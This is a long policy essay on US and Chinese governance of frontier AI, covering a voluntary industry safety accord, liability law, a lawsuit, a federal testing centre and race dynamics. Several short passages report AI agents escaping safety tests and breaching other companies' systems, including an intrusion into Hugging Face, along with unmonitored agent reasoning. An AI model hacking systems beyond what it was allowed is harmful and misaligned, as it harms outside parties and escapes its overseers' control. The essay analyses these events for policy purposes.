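| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack other systems | The company's staff | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
| Internal team | Confirm that the controls work and that problems get fixed | The company's staff | Whether the team can stop a project |
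| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | An outsider the company chooses | The auditor's qualifications and access, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Independent directors | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The accord's best feature is that it covers training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) ties the clause on hacking to the signatories' own incidents. By then, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) noted in August, Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Unlike SB 53's reporting rule, the accord plainly covers events like the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody can enforce it.

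The outside auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company chooses those controls. OpenAI's controls for its July hacking tests did not include monitoring the agents' reasoning, so an auditor could have found them all in working order despite that gap. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made the broader point that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

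Some reports also overstate what the accord contains. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes a commitment to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but the text promises only independent assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised to admit embedded evaluators.

The board committee has a similar weakness at companies with a dominant owner. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could remove directors who overruled him on a release.

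### What follows a breach

The accord sets no penalty and names no agency to supervise it. The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had not said how it would monitor the companies.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, where the law required each agreement to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he judges the accord by that standard. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. The signatories used "will" only to promise regular meetings on safety standards.

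Those meetings could matter for the antitrust problem Amodei had raised. Martin thinks companies could plausibly read Trump's signature as a sign that federal antitrust enforcers would not take action against them. Relying on that would be risky because Ferguson, whose agency enforces antitrust law, had already expressed suspicion of requests for exemptions.

The accord's closing lines, which are firmer than the passage Martin criticises, say that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A public commitment can have legal effects because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the primary enforcement mechanism he knew of.

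That mechanism is slow because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC would also have to show that a company's statement was misleading, which is hard when the company promises "robust" controls and decides for itself what "robust" means.

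### How well companies kept earlier promises

The Biden administration obtained similar pledges in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from eight more that September. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended Trump's lunch but did not sign the new accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

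Officials in 2023 saw the pledges as a stopgap until Congress passed laws. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the White House knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked that order after he returned to office.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise than the 2026 accord, which has no condition under which a company must not develop or deploy a model. Each of the 16 promised to publish a safety framework defining what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

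In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security and not disclose it, so outsiders cannot tell from a low score whether it broke its promise. The new accord has the same defect because it does not require anyone to publish an audit.

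In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests, TIME reported. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and no official had the job of deciding who was right.

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft made another pledge, signing ten principles for responsible development after talks that began at a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

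### The best case for voluntary terms

Voluntary promises do have the advantage of speed. The companies signed the accord less than three weeks after their leaders' public appeals, while California took a year to replace its vetoed bill. The companies can also change their methods as soon as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the fullest defence of the accord. It argues that audits can find a flawed process before anyone is hurt, and that companies can choose a technically competent auditor without waiting for the state to license one. If something still goes wrong, the audit record would help a court distinguish recklessness from honest error. Courts might also come to treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care, which could bind companies that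 never signed.

There is also some evidence of voluntary restraint. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress. But outsiders cannot know how often a company considered cancelling a release and then released the model anyway.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His earlier piece on the administration's national AI framework, *The empty national AI policy framework*, puts the principle more bluntly: "Power does not regulate itself." Sanger's comparison with other industries supports Wheeler's argument, pointing out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft.

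Financial pressure is the harder problem, and the accord does not relieve it. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported a 2025 operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position needs new customers quickly, and computing time spent on safety tests can't be used to improve its product. Flexibility is a good reason for a law to set goals and leave the methods to companies, as the EU's Code of Practice largely does, but a much weaker reason to have no law.

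Cato also sees a danger that safety advocates tend to mention less. Because the accord does not define the government's role, officials could punish a company with little need to justify it. Even companies that kept their commitments could not be sure of avoiding punishment.

### Is existing law enough?

Trump's claim that the government already has enough power is partly true. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to commit fraud or hack a bank under laws that long predate AI. The claim is much weaker for loss of control over AI. The table shows what the main bodies of American law can do before and after harm occurs.

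| Body of law | Before harm | After harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Deters carelessness through the threat of lawsuits | Makes sellers pay for injuries and property damage from defective products | Models in testing are not yet on sale, and purely financial losses mostly do not count |
| Computer-crime law | Lets prosecutors charge people who plan or attempt a hack | Punishes intentional hacking and lets victims sue | A person must have intended the unauthorised access |
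| Consumer law | Lets regulators seek orders against deceptive or unfair practices | Brings further orders and sometimes money | It requires a misleading claim or substantial injury to consumers |

The Hugging Face intrusion falls into most of these gaps. The research model behind it was never on sale, and OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack anyone. Even if the company should have known that an escape was likely, that would not amount to intent. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims bring civil suits but excludes claims over negligently designed software. Hugging Face could sue for ordinary negligence, but courts often limit such claims when the loss is only financial, as much of the cost of rebuilding servers would be.

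Courts can adapt old law to new products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. That case concerned a product on the market and a death that had already happened. None of the laws in the table generally requires a developer to test a model for loss of control, report an escape or let an inspector in. Trump said at the September summit that the FBI and the Justice Department already regulated AI, but they usually investigate and prosecute suspected crimes.

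The federal government has also used a stronger tool, its export-control powers, to temporarily ban one of Anthropic's advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had this ban in mind when it "voluntarily" limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In June Trump had signed an order asking companies for early access to new models, after cutting the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The White House did not publish the framework for these reviews, and Nolan reported that smaller laboratories complained the secrecy could give some competitors a head start.

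The government can sometimes stop a model without a new law. But a developer cannot look up in advance what it must do to avoid this, and the public cannot check whether officials treated two companies alike. A statute could fix both problems, so there is an argument for binding rules even if the government already has some power to act.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and will test how far existing law can restrict AI development. The plaintiffs also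 quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

The choice of law is shrewd because California's unfair-competition statute lets a judge forbid conduct that a business has only proposed, so the plaintiffs do not have to wait for a catastrophe. They must show that they have lost money or property themselves, which the state's attorney general does not have to do in his separate case against OpenAI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert its own resources to respond to the conduct, which gives the non-profits a way to sue.

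The remedy will be harder to win. A judge would have to decide that building frontier models is "unfair", a word the statute does not define, and then say which models are too advanced. California courts sometimes refuse to apply this statute when they would have to settle complex economic policy. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is foreseeable, but they are mostly forecasts, and the same executives say their companies can manage the risk.

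If the non-profits win, Trump will have been right that existing law can restrain AI developers, though his claim was about federal power and the win would come under state law, by means he would surely dislike. If the court rules that only a legislature can set such limits, the case for new legislation becomes stronger. A dismissal because the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of loss needed to sue would settle very little.

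### A testing centre without a statute

Without a binding rule, the federal government depends heavily on CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for independent knowledge of frontier models. The centre began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is a tenth of the $100 million threshold that California's vetoed bill set for the cost of a single training run.

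The centre also lacks a permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose systems the centre might be expected to test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

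Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political staff will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether its findings have changed.

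Private evaluators can fill only part of the gap, because the companies can limit their access or stop using them. Agents are also harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they examine every step.

The centre could take on the role Amodei proposes for it only if Congress gave it a legal right to inspect models, a far larger staff and some protection from the White House.

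## China's own rules and the argument that restraint loses the race

Opponents of binding rules have argued for years that a country that restrains its AI developers will fall behind one that does not. Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, that they must not leave the United States far behind China, reflects this argument. China does regulate its developers, in some ways more heavily than any American state does, but its published rules mostly concern the content that chatbots produce and contain little about loss of control.

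### The race argument, with numbers

Mint's *Trump's no 'guardrails' to Xi 'human control'* quotes Trump's short version of the argument: "Whoever wins AI...WINS". In a fuller version, the United States makes its developers wait between models and China does not, so Chinese companies catch up and then pull ahead. If AI systems can help build their successors, a small lead may keep growing, and Congress could not win it back by repealing the law. The leading country would have the best tools for cyberattack and defence, others would have to adopt its standards, and it would decide how much safety the world gets. The dangerous system that American restraint was meant to prevent would exist anyway, in a country without a free press or independent courts to expose an accident.

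Someone can accept all of this and still think that AI is very dangerous. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly for this reason.

The two developers in the earlier example, A and B, can stand for two countries. Suppose only A imposes the penalty of 3 for rushing. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A rushes and pays 3 | 7, 2 | 1, 4 |

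Whatever the other does, A does better by being careful and B does better by rushing, so A ends up with 2 and B with 10. Without any penalty, both would have rushed and earned 4 each, so the law lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises B's by 6.

This depends on a joint race being worth 4 to each side. If a joint race would instead end in disaster, leaving each with 0, A is better off bound, with 2. But A would then have a reason to be careful even without a law, since 2 beats 0 when B rushes. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If A could convince B that it would never slow down, B would do best to be careful, and A would get 10. Officials therefore have a reason to sound more reckless than they are, which leads to disaster if both sides do it and then follow through.

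So far a careful A has been safe from B's accidents. That is hard to believe of software that can spread over the internet. Suppose instead that each country that rushes has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, independently of the other, and that any accident costs both countries an amount H. If only B rushes, the risk is 10 percent. If both rush, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. A can then expect

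2 − 0.10H if the law binds only A, and 4 − 0.19H if both rush.

Binding itself is better for A once H exceeds 2 ÷ 0.09, or about 22.

| A's expected result | H = 0 | H = 30 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is bound, and B rushes | 2 | −1 | −8 |
| Both rush | 4 | −1.7 | −15 |
| Both are careful | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The case for restraint depends on how much A's own care lowers the total risk. If B alone had a 90 percent chance of causing the accident, A's care would lower the total only from 91 to 90 percent, and H would have to exceed 200 for restraint to be the better choice. When B is very reckless, A therefore has little reason to restrain itself alone but strong reason to seek an agreement. Defenders of the race can reasonably reply that falling behind could raise the total risk if A builds more safely than B even when it hurries, and can use its lead to protect others.

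### What China requires of its developers

The main Chinese rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must use lawfully obtained training data, uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the state. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots, it must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, these two requirements work much like a licence. When a model produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter.

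A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out the criteria for the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not loss of control. Since September 2025, separate measures have required companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

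China's official guidance does address loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles, but the framework carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks but sets no test that developers must pass.

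The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the Chinese public. If a Chinese research model escaped from an internal test, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, the measures would not apply, although ordinary hacking law might. California's SB 53 already requires more on this danger than these Chinese texts do. China does bind its developers, contrary to the premise of the race argument, but its rules barely address loss of control.

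But Chinese officials do not always need a statute. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start. They could presumably halt a training run as abruptly. In July 2026 officials discussed the security risks of powerful models with Alibaba and other companies, and one option was to restrict foreign access to the best models, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. The talks were at an early stage and the officials planned no enforcement.

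China's experience also counts against the broadest form of the race argument, that any binding rule makes a country lose the race. Chinese developers gained on American ones while having to pass pre-launch checks that the Americans did not face. But those checks come at the end of development, so they are weak evidence of what a rule that delays training would do.

### Xi's words and Trump's paraphrase

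In one of his 14 September posts, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping had promised to do "absolutely nothing" to hold AI back. RedState (2026) reproduces the post in full.

Xi had spoken twice that weekend in New Delhi, at a summit of BRICS, a group of large developing countries. Neither speech contains such a promise. The nearest passage is a complaint about American trade restrictions in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I* (Xi, 2026), where he said that cutting off supply chains would not hold back China's development. The next day, in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to "work faster to evolve a consensus-based global AI governance framework".

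Xi had been more specific in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the *Full text* published by Xinhua (Xi, 2026). In the Chinese text, he ended by saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control.

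Trump repeated his claim on 24 September, a few hours before he met Xi at the White House. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reported that Xi said at the welcoming ceremony that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In the talks, he proposed continued dialogue on AI's risks and joint work against misuse, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

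Xi wants AI to spread quickly and has no plan to stop it, as Trump said, but Trump was wrong to present that as a decision to leave AI alone. Still, Xi did not announce any new duty for Chinese developers in these speeches, so the speeches do not show that China is ready to bind itself.

### How large the American lead is

The gap in computing power is very large. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

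Epoch's researchers based the estimate on satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred a maximum power of 286 megawatts. The site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) suggest similar figures. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Huawei plans to expand the site by more than 70 percent by 2028, but that would bring it to only about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now, and Colossus 2 is also growing.

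One site doesn't represent the whole country, and China is building others. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that another campus in the region should reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027, about the size of OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, and that its first part cost one-fifth as much as comparable American projects.

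But China lacks chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power produced of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and still about 100-fold in 2028.

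The gap in models is much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025. They came close, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest publicly released American ones. American laboratories also hold stronger models that they have not released. The Business Times reported that Chinese models had nearly 60 percent of American companies' usage on the marketplace OpenRouter in July, but that share reflects low prices as well as ability.

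The difference in computing power alone would lead to a longer delay. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with one-fourteenth of the computing power would need about two and a half years to catch up (log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 halvings, times 8 months). Chinese developers must be making up much of the shortfall in other ways, perhaps through more efficient methods, foreign data centres and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). To the extent that they learn from American models, slower American releases would slow them too.

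Some rules would use up more of the American lead than others. Suppose the lead is six months and a law imposes a 90-day wait before developers can use each much more capable model to help build the next. If each wait delays American developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers do not slow down, two waits use up the lead. This is a serious objection to Amodei's speed limit as a purely American law, but a weak one to requirements for incident reports or for audits that run alongside development. Rules that make companies guard their model weights against theft would help to preserve the lead.

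Decisions about chip exports could matter more than any of these. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that permitted sales on that scale would struggle to argue that safety audits endangered its lead. By July, H200s had begun to reach China in small numbers.

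### Chinese safety researchers and China's international proposals

Chinese officials tend to treat prominent AI safety researchers as advisers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has signed international statements calling for limits that AI systems must not cross. Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his teaching and research. In February 2025, several state-backed institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Chinese scholars also joined a panel organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, which drew accusations of foreign influence in Washington.

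These researchers have access to officials, but they cannot organise a campaign against government policy. Nor can they expect a court to stop a state-backed project, so a lawsuit like Public Citizen's is unlikely in Beijing. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Chinese researchers who stay silent about a dangerous project are satisfied with it. American advocates have less reason to expect a friendly hearing from their president, but they can publish what they find and sue.

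Abroad, Xi has put most effort into the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. Its members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no EU country, according to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026). Xi has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a network of centres for applying AI. This help does not restrain any frontier developer, though it may be valuable to the countries that receive it.

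In New Delhi Xi also proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, which the summit's joint declaration did not mention. ETV Bharat takes the omission as a sign that other members have doubts, but this is weak evidence because the declaration came out the day before Xi made the proposal publicly. The proposal itself raises a harder problem, since a government that feared loss of control above all else would be more cautious about promoting the release of models it could never recall.

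### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, and by July their governments were preparing the first official AI talks of Trump's second term, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams had held "candid" exchanges. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the two sides would set up a regular dialogue and that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other.

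After the September summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They had also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would share more than the White House has published about its own reviews of American models.

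Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding, as Bessent described it, covers much more but doesn't define "involved".

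If an escaped system crosses a border, a warning channel lowers the chance that one government mistakes the accident for an attack. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the channel's value depends on who staffs it and how seriously each government takes it. The channel does not oblige either country to prevent the accident. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

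### Does China fear loss of control too?

Supporters of an international agreement answer the race argument by saying that China's leaders have their own reasons to fear an uncontrollable AI. The ruling party already supervises what chatbots write, so it would be unlikely to welcome a system it could not supervise. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's September remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster named loss of control as one of the risks to manage, according to The Business Times' *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI*.

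There are good reasons to doubt that this fear would lead to restraint. "Human control" can mean political control over what AI produces, although the end of Xi's July speech is hard to read so narrowly. Whatever it believes about the danger, a trailing country also gains when the leading one slows down. In the July speech, Xi called for safety and also opposed "overstretching" national security, China's usual term for American export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, read the speech as a warning that China "will not let anyone tell China what to do with AI".

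Chinese regulators have written detailed tests for forbidden political content but, in the rules described above, none for loss of control. They know how to bind their developers and have so far chosen to do so only for other dangers. The American federal government has not set binding tests for loss of control either, which suggests that both governments take the danger seriously enough to discuss it but are not yet willing to accept the trade-offs of preventing it.

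These doubts are a reason not to rely on Chinese promises, but a weaker reason to refuse a conditional law, which would bind American developers only while China enforced a matching rule. In the example, such a law removes the outcome in which a careful A gets 2 while B gets 10. Either both countries are bound and get 8, or neither is bound and they get 4. Each country would still need a way to check the other's compliance, which is also the main difficulty for a treaty to ban superintelligence.

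## Claims that AI critics serve foreign interests

If slowing the American AI industry would help China, China might welcome efforts to slow it. In 2026 several American politicians and investors went further and claimed that foreign powers were behind the opposition to AI. Most of them meant opponents of data centres, who mainly complain about electricity bills, water use and strain on the power grid. Far fewer claims concern safety advocates who want rules against loss of control over AI, although some accusers treat the two groups as one.

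Accounts that probably came from China campaigned covertly against American data centres but reached almost no one. By early December 2026, prosecutors had not announced charges against anyone in either group for opposing AI on China's behalf.

### How the claim spread

An early accusation was aimed at a British research non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Justice Department whether GovAI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The act requires agents of a foreign government, political party, organisation or person to register and disclose their work.

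According to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, Cruz pointed to a San Francisco conference that GovAI planned to host with Britain's AISI, the government body that tests advanced models. He also mentioned GovAI's Senate testimony, lobbying and comments on American policy. GovAI answered that it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities. Cruz could cite a joint activity with a foreign government body, which many later accusers could not, but hosting an event together does not show that one host takes orders from the other. No violation has come to light, and GovAI was still publishing on American AI law in 2026.

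The version about China took shape in May 2026, when the Bitcoin Policy Institute published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute is a Washington think tank that promotes Bitcoin and American computing infrastructure. The report's author, Sam Lyman, had been a senior adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, before that, public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. He alleged that a campaign against American AI was supported by Chinese and Russian state media, a network of non-profits funded by the American businessman Neville Roy Singham, and money from European billionaires.

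Republicans in Congress took up the report within weeks. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing. They cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* describes the evidence as funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment. When reporters asked President Trump that day whether he worried that China was paying for the movement, he said no and praised his recent meeting with the Chinese, according to the aggregator ThreatCluster's *Republicans Investigate China's Alleged Funding* (2026).

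Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a stronger claim in a 10 June letter to Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general. Cotton (2026) blamed "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party" and asked for a full investigation. In a July letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), six House members asked the Justice Department to examine whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or chip exports should register under FARA.

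By September Trump had changed his mind. On 14 September, in the same series of posts in which he called the danger from AI a "hoax", he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. He claimed that China benefits and did not name anyone who takes its orders, but the word "Traitors" suggests he was accusing some opponents of disloyalty to the United States.

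Two days later the Justice Department published a notice reminding citizens and non-citizens that anyone who acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign power must register or notify the government, and that failure to do so can mean up to five years in prison. The activities it listed included "public demonstrations designed to further the propaganda or other goals" of that power. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, points out that the notice did not mention AI or data centres and named no person or group. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes the department's promises not to inhibit constitutionally protected speech and not to let anyone's political beliefs or associations illegitimately influence its decisions.

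Readers can only infer whether the department had AI's critics in mind. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, argues from the timing that it did. He summarises the notice as covering anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, but omits its central condition that the person must be acting as that power's agent. Lawyers who advise companies read the notice as a general sign of stricter enforcement. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, did not connect it with AI. The department had also announced in August, before Trump's posts, that it would revise its FARA rules. Still, Izant and Turgeon (2026), in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*, considered the notice unusual, and a reader who had seen the president's posts that week could easily have connected them with it.

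### Data-centre opponents and safety advocates

A family in Utah that opposes a data centre may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. A safety advocate may accept new data centres if outsiders test the models that run in them. Dario Amodei wants the law to slow frontier AI, yet his company needs enormous data centres. In January 2025 he also published an essay supporting strict controls on chip exports to China, controls that the groups in Singham's network oppose.

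Accusers who link the two groups usually point to Senator Bernie Sanders, who belongs to both. In March 2026 he introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. On 29 April he hosted a 75-minute panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of its four speakers came from China: Xue Lan, a government adviser from Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue called the AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for some cooperation on safety.

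The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report opens with this panel and calls it the culmination of an influence campaign against data centres. Cotton mentioned the panel in the same paragraph as foreign donations to data-centre opponents. In a September post quoted by Klippenstein, Trump wrote that people who think AI will destroy the world, and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood, are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

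Audiences should know that Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Both men have also often appeared in Chinese state media. But they spoke under their own names at a public event, and Sanders invited them for their knowledge of AI safety. Bessent mocked the senator for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. By November, Bessent expected to exchange methods with the Chinese government for testing advanced models. This was not pure hypocrisy, because officials negotiating for their country are in a different position from a senator giving foreign experts a platform, but it does show that talking to Chinese experts about AI's dangers is not evidence of disloyalty.

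Other politicians have distinguished between the groups. Representative Nathaniel Moran signed the July letter about foreign influence two days before he helped introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. He evidently saw no conflict between suspecting that foreign money was involved in the fight over data centres and wanting the law to require that AI systems can be shut down.

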